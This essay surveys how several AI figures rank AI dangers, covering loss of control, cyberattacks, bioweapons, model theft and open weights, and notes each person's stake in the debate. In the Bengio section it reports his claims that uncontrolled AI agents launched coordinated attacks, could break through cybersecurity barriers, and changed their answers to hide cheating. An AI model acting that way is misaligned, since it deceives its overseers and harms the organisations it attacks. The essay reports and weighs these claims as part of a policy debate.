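**Yoshua Bengio**, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, often discusses cyberattacks but puts loss of control first. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that he sees autonomous action as the central threat because agents may "have the ability to get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company". In his speech at the UN Security Council, he said that uncontrolled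 agents had launched coordinated attacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He does not rank any of the three claims about hackers in these statements, since the attacker he describes is the AI system itself.

In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio warns that people could use AI's intelligence for harmful ends, and that an AI could also have harmful goals of its own. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build trustworthy AI, and Canada and Germany awarded it C$300 million in September 2026. Public concern about uncontrolled AI helps LawZero's case for funding. The *International AI Safety Report* is a separate source of evidence and doesn't necessarily represent Bengio's views. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

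**Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, ranks biological weapons above cyberattacks. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill on the scale of a biological attack, and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. He was still warning about AI-assisted bioweapons in November, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). His comparison concerns the third claim, but Anthropic's security policies show that the company also worries about the first, model theft.

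Amodei has a large financial interest in Anthropic, which recently listed on the stock market. His warnings could make its products seem powerful and encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but they could also frighten investors. HeadTopics reports that Hinton dismisses the suspicion that the warnings are self-serving and believes Amodei is acting on principle.

**Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor**, computer scientists associated with Princeton, reject the idea that AI makes catastrophe likely enough to dominate policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that problems such as inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy matter far more if AI spreads like earlier technologies. They expect defenders to benefit from AI and would put most protection outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing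 from fraud, but the recipient's mail system can check for other signs. They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because a failure at one of them could affect everyone. Both have a professional stake in this debate because they wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI.

Narayanan and Hinton were both senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Kapoor was in its writing group. People can contribute to the same review of the evidence and still rank the dangers very differently, because the evidence doesn't determine how much weight to give an unprecedented disaster.

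**Mark Zuckerberg**, Meta's chief executive, argued for publishing weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He accepted much of the first claim, saying that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that most technology companies are poorly prepared to stop them from stealing models. He concluded that closing models would leave them in the hands of a few large companies and those adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without. Meta had a commercial reason to favor open models, because it earned most of its money from advertising and didn't want to depend on a rival's closed ones. His argument also assumes that theft is hard to prevent. If Brundage is right that companies can protect the weights at a reasonable cost, they have a better alternative than giving every model away.
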